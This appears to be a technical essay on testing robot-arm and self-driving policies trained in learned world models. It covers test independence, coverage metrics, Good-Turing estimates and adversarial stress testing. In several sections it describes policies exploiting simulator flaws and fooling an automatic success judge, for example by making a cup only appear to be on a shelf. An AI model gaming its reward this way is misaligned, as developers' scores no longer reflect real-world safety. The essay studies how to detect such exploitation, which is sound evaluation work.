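The LIBERO gains are large. The real-world gains are promising but uncertain, because each success rate comes from 40 trials. HaWMPO's policy succeeded 32 times and the original policy 27 times, so the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −7 to +32 percentage points. Chen and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. World-Gymnast's gain on the eggplant task was far too large to be luck, so training in an imperfect world model can improve a policy's real-world performance. But a real-world gain does not show that the policy's score inside the world model is accurate. To check that, developers need the same policy's scores in both the world model and the real world.

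### Two driving reports from November 2026

The Chinese car maker Xiaomi trained a driving policy inside its world model, using scenes built from the training and validation recordings of NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that the policy collided in 0.4% of 1,000 scenes from NAVSIM's test set, compared with 1.2% and 1.4% for two existing policies.

Xiaomi tested the policy on streets it hadn't seen in training, but almost certainly in the same world model. Xiaomi doesn't state outright that the world model was the same, but the description covers only one simulator, and the pictures of the test show scenes generated by the world model.

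Xiaomi's hybrid simulator calculates collisions from the vehicles' positions, so the policy could not avoid one by making a car disappear from the video. The policy could still adapt to the simulator's simplified model of how the car moves, or to unrealistic behaviour by other traffic. One of Xiaomi's examples raises the second possibility. When a vehicle has stopped in the lane ahead, one of the existing policies waits behind it and is hit from behind by another car. The newly trained policy steers around the stopped vehicle and avoids the crash. But most real drivers would brake for a stationary car. If the car behind was following a fixed path, training in this simulator would teach a policy that waiting is dangerous, and the policy would score better on the test for having learned that.

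The comparison also favours Xiaomi's policy because it was trained on generated images, while the existing policies may have had no earlier exposure to them. Some of the difference could come from this familiarity rather than better driving. The collision counts are also small, at 4 for Xiaomi's policy against 12 and 14 for the existing ones. Two equally safe policies with 16 collisions between them would split them at least as unevenly as 4 and 12 about 8% of the time.

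Xiaomi has some evidence for its simulator. It ranked six versions of its policy on hazardous lane changes and late braking, and reports that the rankings correlated with tests in real vehicles, with magnitudes of 0.88 and 0.84. With only six versions, the 95% intervals reach down to about 0.24 and 0.09. The result would bear on exploitation of the world model only if some of the six had trained in it, and Xiaomi describes them only as versions of its policy.

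In *X-World 1.6* (2026), the car maker XPeng reports that it has run its full procedure for training policies in the X-World model, and that its own road testers noticed "qualitative improvements" in how the resulting policy drives. XPeng gives no road-test figures, but the remark is worth something because real roads are the most independent test available. A policy that depended heavily on vanishing cars or impossible braking would probably have driven badly enough for the testers to notice.

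The remark is weak evidence beyond that. The testers worked for the developer, and XPeng doesn't say how far they drove, what they compared, or whether they knew which version they were in. They could easily have noticed smoother braking, but not a doubling in the rate of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 km. The remark also doesn't show whether the policy's simulated results were accurate.

To explain how such training can work, XPeng refers readers to RoXDrive, a method published in 2026 by Lin, Zheng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on X-World. In RoXDrive, the world model stays frozen while the policy learns from rewards for safety, progress, comfort and keeping to the centre of the lane. Freezing the world model makes results repeatable but leaves its errors in place throughout training. XPeng stresses that these details do not describe its in-house training, so nobody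 can use RoXDrive to judge the policy that the testers drove.

XPeng's other results compare X-World 1.6 with version 1.0. Reviewers judged that the new version reproduced a policy's known failures more faithfully in 19% of cases, about equally well in 77.4%, and less faithfully in 3.6%. These figures don't show how often either version reproduces a failure. The company also acknowledges that the model may not faithfully restore parts of a scene that have been hidden for a long time. A policy trained in it could learn that a cyclist who disappears behind a lorry may never reappear, and a test in X-World could miss this error because the simulated cyclist may not reappear there either.

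### Degrees of independence

A test becomes more independent as it shares less with training. The main options catch different errors.

| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes in the same world model | Behaviour that works only in the training scenes | Errors that the model also makes in new scenes |
| A different world model | Exploits that depend on one network's quirks | Errors that both networks learned |
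| A physics simulator | Objects that jump, vanish or pass through each other | Wrong values for friction, unrealistic sensors or people |
| Real trials | All of these errors, if they affect a trial | Failures too rare to occur in the trials |

Xiaomi used new scenes, which are the weakest check. A good result there provides little evidence about exploitation, but a poor one is still useful, because a policy that fails in the world it practised in has a problem its developers should investigate.

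Testing a policy in a second world model helps only if that model makes different mistakes from the one used for training. Two models trained on the same fleet's recordings may both show drivers giving way too readily. Models from different companies may also be related. WoVR and X-World 1.6 both started from the same public video network, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, although one simulates robot arms and the other traffic. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested policies in its own world model and in a baseline, and both made the tasks look easier than they were on the real robot, so a developer who used one to check the other would have missed the error.

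Developers can measure this overlap by replaying the trained policy's real failures in both models. Suppose the training model shows 30 of 100 real failures as successes, and the second model shows 24 of those 30 as successes too. The second model then catches only 6 of the first model's 30 false successes. If the models' errors were unrelated and the second model also showed 30% of real failures as successes, it would catch about 21.

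A physics simulator is unlikely to share a video network's errors about contact. *BranchDrive* (2026) tests driving predictions by using a conventional simulator, rather than the model under test, to calculate what follows from each possible action. The paper warns that its results are not evidence of exact effects in the real world. A policy trained on generated video may also fail in a physics simulator only because the images look different. Running the original policy in the same simulator helps distinguish an exploit from a problem with unfamiliar images, since the change in images affects both policies.

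Real trials establish what a policy does in the situations they include. In *XPACE* (2026), the simulator and policy are trained together, so they are not independent. The researchers therefore sensibly use the simulator only to identify the kind of mistake a policy makes, and measure success rates on a real robot.

Even real trials lose some independence if the same automatic judge scores both training and testing. Scardecchia and Yang checked their judge on 24 successes and 24 failures by real robots. It labeled six of the failures as successes and made no other errors. A policy trained with such a judge may learn to make a cup look as if it were on the shelf when it isn't, and the judge will accept that in a video of a real robot as readily as in a generated one.

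### A test protocol

Developers can check for exploitation with a modest number of real trials if they plan the test before training begins.

1. They set aside a second world model, built from different recordings and a different starting network if possible, along with a set of scenes and a judge that training will not use.
2. They save the original policy, train a copy in the first world model, and choose the final version without looking at any of the reserved tests. Ha and Schmidhuber chose their temperature by its results in the real game, and Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each group of LIBERO tasks by how well it worked there. Both choices are reasonable for research, but they make the reported result look slightly better than a fresh test would.
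3. They run the original and the trained policy in the training model, the second model, a physics simulator if one exists for the task, and reality, using matching starting scenes. People score a sample of every set of videos.
4. They try the rollouts on which the two world models disagree first on the real robot, because these are the likeliest exploits. They also try a random sample of those on which the models agree, since otherwise they would never find a shared error.
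5. They replay the trained policy's real failures in the training model and count how many appear as successes.
6. If they use any of these recordings to correct the world model, they collect new ones for the next test.

*Rollback* (2026) compares a world model before and after an update by replaying 64 real episodes of a curling task. Those episodes were part of the data used for the update, so the improvement doesn't show how well the model would do on new attempts.

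The comparison in step 3 works because of how a constant bias behaves. If the shares of real failures shown as successes (f) and of real successes shown as failures (m) stay the same during training, the earlier formula linking the real success rate s to the generated rate p gives

p_after − p_before = (1 − m − f)(s_after − s_before).

If the model is accurate enough to be useful, the factor 1 − m − f is between 0 and 1, so the gain in the generated world cannot exceed a real gain unless training has changed the error rates.

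Suppose the world model shows 10% of real failures as successes (f) and 5% of real successes as failures (m). If a policy's real success rate improves from 70% to 78%, its generated success rate should rise from 69.5% to 76.3%. If it rises to 90% instead and m has not changed, f must now be about 72%. The world model is the same, but the policy now fails mostly in ways that the model shows as successes. A developer who corrected the new score using the old error rates would estimate a real success rate of 94%.

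The real trials cost the most. A team needs about 290 trials of each policy, seven times as many as in the HaWMPO comparison, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement in success rate from 70% to 80%. A driving team would again have to compare braking times and gaps instead of crashes.

### What would show that the problem is small

Exploitation might be rare in ordinary use. Modern video models are far better than the one Ha and Schmidhuber trained on random play. Developers also usually start with a policy that already imitates people and train it fairly briefly. Chen and colleagues, for instance, used 200 training steps. A short search from a sensible starting point has less opportunity to find strange exploits than a long one from scratch.

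The most convincing evidence of whether a policy exploits its world model would come from following the same policy through a much longer training run. Developers could save it after 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps and measure each version's success rate in the world model and in reality. If the two rates kept rising together, exploitation would be a minor concern for that task. If the rate in the world model kept rising while the real one levelled off or fell, developers would know roughly when exploitation began.

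The share of failures that the world model shows as successes should also stay the same. *Rollback* replayed failed episodes of another task in its world model 40 times, and its reward model scored none of them as a success. This is encouraging, but with 40 replays the true rate of false successes could still be as high as 7%. A direct test for exploitation would have to use failures recorded from the policy after its training in the world model had ended.

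For driving, XPeng could already provide such evidence, because it has a policy trained in its world model and people who test that policy on real roads. It could publish how often safety drivers had to intervene per 1,000 km before and after training, alongside the change that X-World predicted for the same routes.

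## How much of the real world does a test set cover?

Even an accurate and independent test provides no evidence about situations it leaves out. Coverage, the share of real situations that a test set represents, can't be calculated until someone decides what to count. The figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of scene | Share of driving time | Share of injury crashes | In the test set? |
|---|---|---|---|
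| Steady driving in lane | 90% | 20% | Yes |
| Junctions | 9.9% | 60% | Yes |
| Pedestrian in the roadway | 0.1% | 20% | No |

This test set covers 67% of scene types, 99.9% of driving time and 80% of injury crashes. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures as the test set's coverage.

Real recordings raise the same problem, as de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) show in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*. They took highD, a public set of drone recordings with more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways, and searched it for ten categories of scenario, such as cut-ins and overtaking. One of their measures is

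time coverage = moments that belong to at least one scenario / all moments.

Coverage was about 75%, because in the remaining quarter of the time no other vehicle was doing anything on the list. Adding an eleventh category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", raised coverage to 100% without any more driving. The team also points out that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would be enough for 100% coverage.

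### Counting combinations

Suppose engineers describe an operational design domain by eight attributes: road type, weather, light, traffic density, speed, road surface, the type of other road user, and what that road user does. If each has four possible values, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, and two more attributes would make over a million. Engineers therefore often count smaller combinations instead. For k attributes with v values each,

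t-way coverage = combinations of t values that occur in some test / [C(k, t) × vᵗ],

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes from k. With eight attributes there are 28 pairs of attributes and 16 pairs of values for each, or 448 in total. Every test contains 28 of these pairs at once, so about two dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 448.

Full pairwise coverage therefore takes few tests, but it guarantees little coverage of triples. There are 3,584 triples of values and each test contains 56, so 24 tests can cover at most 38% of them. If a policy fails only when low sun, a wet road and a cyclist occur together, a set of 24 tests with full pairwise coverage will probably miss the fault.

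A common defence of limited test coverage is that most faults involve few factors, but the evidence comes from software in general and may not apply to driving policies. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs revealed more than 90% of software failures. A fault in ordinary software often sits in a branch of the program that two or three inputs trigger, whereas a driving policy has no such branches and its output depends on every pixel it receives. The paper also suggests adding random tests, because some faults need more factors than the chosen combination size, t.

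Combinatorial testing is still a good way to find faults. *ComOpT* (2021) used it on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a conventional simulator and found situations where the car would hit a crossing pedestrian or could not make a simple right turn.

A single test also says little about a combination, since "cyclist, wet road, low sun" includes a cyclist 50 metres away and one five metres away. De Gelder and colleagues therefore count how many examples they have. Let N be the number of recorded scenarios in a given category that have a given tag, such as a truck nearby. Then

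tag coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tag–category pairs).

All 180 tag-category pairs (18 tags and ten categories) occurred at least ten times, so coverage for n = 10 was 100%. But the tags describe only the type, position and movement of nearby cars and trucks, so this figure doesn't measure coverage of pedestrians, rain or darkness.

### Weighting by how often things happen

Pairwise coverage gives the same weight to a combination that occurs every minute and one that occurs once in ten years. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a report from a German software-testing company, shows how the mix of test cases affects measured accuracy, using a program that tells cats from dogs. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, so its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has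 about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would get 90.7%.

Neither tester made a mistake, and either could correct the result with

overall success rate = Σ pᵢsᵢ,

where pᵢ is the real frequency of kind i and sᵢ is the success rate measured for it. Reweighting works only for kinds that someone has tested, however. A tester who had used no dogs at all would have nothing to reweight. To see how much is missing, engineers can calculate

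frequency-weighted coverage = Σ pᵢcᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if the tests include kind i and 0 if they don't.

Finding the frequencies is hard. Eight attributes with four values each have 65,536 joint frequencies, and engineers can't get them by multiplying the frequencies of individual values, because snow is more common in January and cyclists are less common in snow. Wiesbrock proposes that engineers state how often each value occurs, which takes only three numbers per attribute, and write the dependencies as functions, such as temperature depending on the season. An algorithm then calculates the joint frequencies. This makes the task manageable, and Wiesbrock demonstrates it for automatic trains, but any dependency that engineers leave out will also be missing from the tests.

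Weighting by frequency also has an obvious danger, which is the 99.9% in the opening table. A test set can leave out every pedestrian in the roadway and lose almost nothing. Engineers can add a second weight for harm, hᵢ:

harm-weighted coverage = Σ pᵢhᵢcᵢ / Σ pᵢhᵢ.

*Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) provides a partial basis for weighting test scenarios. Its framework compares a scenario's share of everyday driving, of crashes and near-crashes recorded by instrumented cars, and of national crash statistics. A scenario that is rare in everyday driving but common in the national statistics deserves many tests. However, crash statistics show the situations in which people crash, and a policy may fail in others. Few human drivers overlook someone because of a bright yellow jacket, so a weight based on human crashes would have given Koopman's example almost no importance.

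### The chance of meeting something new

All these measures start from a list of known kinds. Statisticians can also estimate how much is missing from the list, using a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed and Good published in 1953. If f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once among n recorded scenes, then

P(the next scene is of a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n.

If a fleet has recorded 10,000 scenes and 120 kinds of scene appear only once, the chance that the next scene is of a kind never seen before is about 1.2%. Of the 10,000 recorded scenes, 120 have no other scene of their kind in the collection, and the next scene is about as likely to be unmatched as a recorded scene picked at random.

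In Koopman's heavy-tail example, a fleet met about 950 of 10,000 kinds of dangerous event in ten million miles. About 905 of those would have occurred exactly once. Dividing ten million miles by 905 gives an estimate of one new kind about every 11,000 miles, which matches the true rate. Unlike a list of repaired faults, the number of kinds seen only once shows how much is still missing.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n, so the typical error for 10,000 scenes is no more than 0.8 percentage points. That limit applies when much of the world is still unseen, so the error on the 1.2% should be smaller. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that no estimator of this quantity is reliable without some assumption about how the samples arise.

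The estimate assumes that scenes are independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail for a fleet. A car that passes a street carnival may record 15 scenes of it. The carnival is then not counted as a single sighting, even though the fleet has met only one carnival, and the estimate comes out too low. Counting the carnival once avoids this error. The estimate also applies only to more driving of the same sort, so a figure from Phoenix in summer doesn't apply to Toronto in winter.

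Most of all, the answer depends on how finely engineers divide scenes into kinds. The same 10,000 scenes could give any of these results.

| How engineers divide the scenes | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway or other road | 0 | 0% |
| Road, weather, light and manoeuvre | 120 | 1.2% |
| Exact position of every road user | 10,000 | 100% |

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measured how much less of the probability is well supported when categories become finer, though not on driving data. It counts a category as poorly supported if it occurs fewer than τ times, and adds up the probability of all such categories. In 1,533 recordings from body-worn motion sensors, this total grew as the categories went from 14 activities to 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, and then to 78 that also included intensity. In another set of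 recordings, with still finer categories, about 95% of the probability lay in those seen fewer than five times. These figures use observed frequencies in place of true ones, so categories that nobody recorded count as zero. The Good-Turing formula estimates the total probability of those unrecorded categories.

Pal and colleagues also show why a small unseen share can matter. If B is the poorly supported share,

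failure rate = (1 − B) × rate in supported kinds + B × rate in the others.

Suppose B is 1.2%, and a policy fails in one in 10,000 familiar scenes but one in 100 unfamiliar ones. 55% of its failures then happen in unfamiliar scenes.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of dividing driving scenes into finer categories. The team used a neural network to sort three-second scenes from the highD dataset into categories. They then calculated how many scenes a dataset needs for 95% confidence that it contains every known category and one hypothetical new category of a chosen frequency.

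| Frequency of the new category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 scenes | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 scenes | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 scenes | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The team trained its network on 9,841 scenes. According to the first row, that is more than enough for 64 categories but less than a third of what 128 categories require.

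The formula behind Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles explains most of the table. To be 95% sure of seeing a category with frequency p, a team needs about 3/p scenes. For a category that occurs once in 9,841 scenes, that is about 29,500 scenes, close to the figure for 128 categories. In the last row the imaginary category is the rarest, so the team needs about 300,000 scenes however many categories there are. The number of scenes needed for "completeness" depends mostly on the frequency of the rarest category, and in the last row engineers choose that frequency themselves. Even in that row, a dataset could count as complete if it contained no events that occur less than once in 83 hours of driving.

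Roßberg and colleagues call their results approximations because they ran far fewer simulations than their own formula required. They also selected roughly equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and scenes without a lane change, so the frequencies of their categories don't match those on a real motorway.

Wiesbrock stops dividing tests into smaller kinds when a *uniformity hypothesis* holds, a software-testing term meaning that any test of a kind is as good as any other. Developers can check this by splitting a kind in two. If the policy fails much more often in one half, the kind was too broad. But splitting doesn't help if the data lack the feature that matters. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that coverage based on automatic grouping is only as complete as the features that describe each scene. Roßberg and colleagues used the positions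 and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so adding more categories would not have produced one for rain.

### Comparing generated scenes with recorded ones

A world model can produce thousands of scenes, and engineers can compare the whole collection with recordings without naming any kinds. A neural network first turns each image or video into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that similar scenes have similar lists. The usual comparison, the Fréchet distance, summarises each collection by its mean μ and its spread Σ:

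d² = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr[Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½],

where r stands for recorded, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the embedding is a single number with standard deviation σ, this becomes (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)².

A generator can have a small distance from the recorded data and still leave out rare scenes. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary scenes, but a mean of 5 in the one recorded scene in 1,000 that shows a pedestrian lying in the road. A generator that never draws such a pedestrian but otherwise matches the recordings has a d² of about 0.0002. A second generator draws every kind of scene at the right frequency but makes each picture slightly too bright, which shifts all its values by 0.1 and gives it a d² of 0.01, more than 50 times as large. A developer who chose by d² would pick the first generator, which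 omits the pedestrian.

Engineers can separate the two kinds of error with *precision* and *recall*:

precision = generated scenes that lie close to a recorded one / all generated scenes,

recall = recorded scenes that lie close to a generated one / all recorded scenes.

A generator that repeatedly draws one sunny street perfectly has high precision and low recall. These two measures are more informative than a single distance, but the generator without the pedestrian would still have a recall of about 99.9%. Engineers would detect its fault only by calculating recall separately for recordings of people lying in the road, where it would be zero. This requires such recordings, but developers want generated worlds mainly for events their cars never recorded. A world model's precision would also fall if it generated a realistic example of something the fleet had never met, such as an elephant.

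Traffic behaviour has a realism score of its own. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, set up a public contest for simulated road users and defined realism as "matching the full distribution of human behavior." The simulator receives one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 continuations of eight seconds each. The score reflects how likely the real continuation was, judging by the simulated ones. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists its nine components, which concern how road users move, how close they come to one another, and whether they stay on the road. The total is a weighted average,

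realism = Σ wₖmₖ, with Σ wₖ = 1,

where mₖ is the score on component k. Collisions count for more than ordinary spacing, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

The extra weight can't make up for events that the data barely contain. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which describes the first winning entry, puts the test set at 44,920 scenes of 9.1 seconds, or about 114 hours. If these were a random sample of city driving at 25 mph, the chance that they included even one injury crash would be about 1%, at the human crash rate in Waymo's cities. The score also depends on what the recorded drivers did. Where a recorded driver gave way, a simulator whose drivers always give way scores well, even if one real driver in 1,000 would have failed to. A perfect simulator would show that failure in only about 3% of its sets of 32 continuations, so the two simulators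 would score almost the same.

Simulated drivers with a higher realism score can drive worse. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the drivers with the highest realism score, 0.755, had learned from 52 days of human driving. They collided more and completed fewer tasks than drivers trained mainly by practising against copies of themselves, which scored about 0.725. Realistic drivers should have some collisions, but the score doesn't show whether simulated drivers collide as often as humans do, or for the same reasons.

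### What engineers request and what the model draws

A test list and a generator can have very different coverage. Engineers may request a pedestrian crossing at night in the rain and get a daytime scene with only cars. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, use this example to argue for counting separately what engineers requested, what the simulator produced, and what counts as evidence:

realised coverage = requested kinds that appear in some run / requested kinds,

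valid coverage = requested kinds that appear in a valid run / requested kinds.

A run is valid if it is plausible, doesn't repeat another run, and its result isn't caused by a simulator fault. Suppose a list has 200 kinds of scene. The world model generates 150 of them as requested, but 30 of those appear only in runs spoiled by a vanishing car, which leaves 120 with a valid run. The list's coverage is 100%, realised coverage is 75%, and valid coverage is 60%.

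Cui and colleagues tried their accounting on DriveArena, which combines a traffic simulator with a neural image generator. They made 360 requests with two driving policies and six text descriptions, including fog at dawn with cyclists. The simulator completed 304 runs and ended the other 56 early. It completed 97% of the five-second runs but only 72% of those lasting 7.5 seconds. The team calls the 304 runs "fully realized", meaning only that they ran to the end. Nobody checked whether the fog or the cyclists appeared, so the 84% completion rate doesn't measure realised coverage.

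Their other experiment shows a risk of pursuing coverage for its own sake. The team collected 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a conventional traffic simulator and judged 690 to be artefacts, such as an emergency stop where two pieces of the map didn't join. They then compared ways of choosing 100 events as tests.

| Rule for choosing | Coverage | Valid failures of the driving system | Artefacts |
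|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.236 | 15 | 55 |
| Highest coverage | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

The rule that maximised coverage found only two more valid failures than chance and admitted the most artefacts, because a strange event often falls into a category of its own and so adds coverage. WM-Cov admitted no artefacts, largely because its rule already penalises events labelled as artefacts. When the team rechecked 141 events, the new labels exactly matched the originals in only 41% of cases. Most disagreements were about which failures were duplicates, and the recheck confirmed every artefact label.

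A model may also generate the event engineers request but show its most common version too often. Suppose engineers request 1,000 scenes of a pedestrian lying in the road, and a parked car partly hides the person in 30% of real cases but only 2% of the generated ones. The list includes the event and every run is valid, but the policy is rarely tested on the harder version. Engineers can detect this by sorting the generated scenes and comparing the proportions with crash reports, or avoid it by placing the parked car themselves.

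*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with generative models, explains that the Good-Turing formula, when applied to generated samples, estimates the chance that the generator's next output will be new, whether or not it is valid. The formula therefore can't detect real-world cases that the generator never produces. If a model repeatedly draws the same five pedestrians, the estimate will be close to zero, even though the road may have thousands of other cases.

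### Objects, layouts, instructions and people

The number of situations grows at least as fast for robot arms as for cars. Even the single task of putting a cup on a shelf has 12,000 combinations if there are 20 cups, ten shelf layouts, ten ways to word the instruction and six arrangements of people nearby. Trying each combination once would take about 480 hours at the rate Ma and colleagues cite for real trials. Covering every pair of conditions might take little more than 200 attempts, but would again leave out most triples, such as a tall cup, a crowded shelf and a child's hand.

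*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) systematically lists what to vary in a test. It starts from a basic task, such as "put carrot on plate", and classifies each change by what it affects. A change is visual if it alters the robot's first image, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if it alters how the robot has to move. A new sink colour is purely visual, calling the carrot "the orange object" is purely semantic, and a heavier carrot that looks the same is purely behavioural. Many changes have several of these effects. The taxonomy has 22 types of change, or axes.

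The list makes gaps in a test easy to see. The new backgrounds, soft toys and unfamiliar objects in the Veo study's edited scenes vary only two or three of the 22 axes. Gao and colleagues' own benchmark covers 13, and the nine it leaves out include both axes for hidden properties, such as weight and friction, which video models also handle badly. Three policies each attempted the benchmark's four basic tasks and 55 variations five times, for a total of 885 real trials. Five trials per condition is very few, since a policy that succeeds in four of them could have a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 99%.

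Testers can't assume that good results on one type of change carry over to another. Across policies, results on different types of visual change had an average correlation of 0.84, so a policy that handled a new plate colour well usually handled a new sink colour too. The average was only 0.02 between changes from different categories. Even within the semantic category it was −0.07, perhaps because understanding "the orange object" and "the object in the sink" takes different abilities. These averages come from a handful of policies, but they suggest that a team could run fewer trials on visual changes and should use the extra trials to test the other changes.

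The taxonomy has two limits for safety testing. It covers only one change at a time, whereas accidents often involve several. Its 22 axes can be paired in 231 ways. It also has no axis for people near the robot. The closest one, *Human Affordances*, concerns instructions such as "hand me something I can use to clean up this mess". A robot could pass a test on every axis without being tested with a person's hand on the table. A developer would have to add axes for where people are, how they move, and whether they are children.

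Weighting test cases by frequency is harder for robots than for cars, because nobody keeps records of how often kitchen shelves are crowded or hands come near a gripper. A company would have to record ordinary use in the homes or factories where it plans to sell its robots.

### Does higher coverage bring fewer surprises?

Coverage is useful for validation only if fleets tested with higher coverage later meet fewer situations that their developers didn't foresee. De Gelder and colleagues and Roßberg and colleagues both measured the coverage of existing recordings, and neither team followed vehicles into service. Cui and colleagues came closest by relating coverage to the failures found with a test set, but those failures occurred in a simulator.

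De Gelder and colleagues also note that their measures concern the conditions engineers designed the vehicle for, while safety depends on the conditions it actually meets. They leave it to future research to measure how well the design conditions represent the actual ones.

A fleet operator could check an estimate of its scenario library's coverage with data it already collects. It would freeze the library and its rules for sorting scenes into kinds, then forecast the share of future scenes whose kind is missing from the library. It would sort the next three months of driving by the same rules. If the forecast is 1.2% and the fleet records 50,000 independent scenes, about 600 should be of missing kinds. If 2,000 are, the earlier recordings didn't represent the new driving, perhaps because the season changed or the service expanded. Repeating the test with a larger library would show whether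 the added scenarios reduced the share of scenes of missing kinds or only raised the coverage score.

The operator should also record the kinds of scene in which safety drivers intervene or near misses occur. If these events are much more common in new kinds of scene than in familiar ones, the way scenes are sorted into kinds captures differences that affect the policy's performance. If they are equally common in both, it probably doesn't, and a higher coverage figure is no reason to expect fewer failures. People would also have to review a sample of the scenes classed as familiar, because software that describes a scene only by the positions and speeds of vehicles would class a flooded road as ordinary driving.

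## How are rare failures found and counted?

A test set can include a situation but run it too few times to show a failure. Suppose a policy crashes in one of every million encounters with a cyclist. Engineers can start looking for the cause after recording one such crash, but they also need the crash rate to decide whether to deploy the policy. Estimating that rate takes far more runs, and the methods that make crashes easier to find also distort how often they occur in testing.

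### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run the simulator many times and count. If each of n independent runs fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is np, with a standard deviation of √[np(1 − p)]. For a rare failure, 1 − p is almost 1, so

relative error ≈ √(np) / np = 1 / √(np).

A relative error of 10% therefore requires np = 100, or about 100 observed failures. At one failure in a million runs, that takes 100 million runs. With 20-second rollouts generated in real time, one simulator would need 63 years to test each new version of the policy, and a thousand simulators would need 23 days. Showing only that the rate is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure, by the same formula as the road-mile calculation.

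### Searching for failures

*Adaptive stress testing* uses a second learning program to make the policy fail. At each time step, this program chooses a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator moves the scene forward, the policy reacts, and the program chooses again. It earns a reward if the run ends in a failure and loses some of it for every unlikely disturbance. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes the goal as finding the most likely path to a failure, which amounts to

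maximise Σ log P(dₜ | sₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure,

where dₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the situation at that moment. Suppose a pedestrian's sideways movement varies from step to step along a normal curve. One lurch of three standard deviations and three steps of one standard deviation move the pedestrian equally far, but the three small steps are about 20 times as likely (e³). The search therefore prefers a pedestrian who drifts into the road to one who leaps.

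Lee applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system without using any knowledge of its inner workings. A variant looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would help developers find what a new version of a policy does worse than the old one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) tested it on a scenario where a pedestrian crosses in front of a car, and redesigned the search so that engineers would not have to restart it for every starting position.

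Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search often returns crashes no driver could have avoided and tends to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures. Engineers could use the EU's time-to-collision limit in the same way, rewarding the search only for crashes that the rule requires a vehicle to avoid.

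Adversarial traffic extends the idea from one pedestrian to many vehicles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a network to control the eight cars nearest to the policy's car. Every tenth of a second, each car could change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations, and the network earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because almost every moment of driving is harmless and gives the network no information about crashes. The team removed the harmless moments, 99.3% of all time steps, and trained on the rest. In one crash the network found, one car cut in from the front right, another moved over from behind on the left, and a third sped up on the right, so the policy's car had nowhere to go.

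Real drivers almost never box a car in this way. The crash shows a situation the policy can't handle, but the crash rate in these runs is unrelated to the rate on real roads.

### Edited images aimed at weak points

For robot arms, developers can search for weak points with edited photographs. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, call their system RoboART. *Red teaming* is the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. RoboART needs only the first image of each attempt, so it works without a world model and without any rollouts:

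1. Engineers choose a condition to test, such as blue light, a new table colour or a person near the table.
2. An image generator edits about 100 ordinary photographs of the robot's table to show that condition. It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model picks the most accurate one or rejects them all.
3. The policy converts each edited image into its internal list of numbers, and the system measures how far this list lies from those of ordinary images.
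4. The system flags an image as abnormal if the distance exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate.
5. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that the system does not flag.

The two policies in the study succeeded in about 65% of ordinary attempts, so the threshold flags about 35 of 100 ordinary images. If it flags 90 of 100 images with a different table height, the predicted success rate is 10%.

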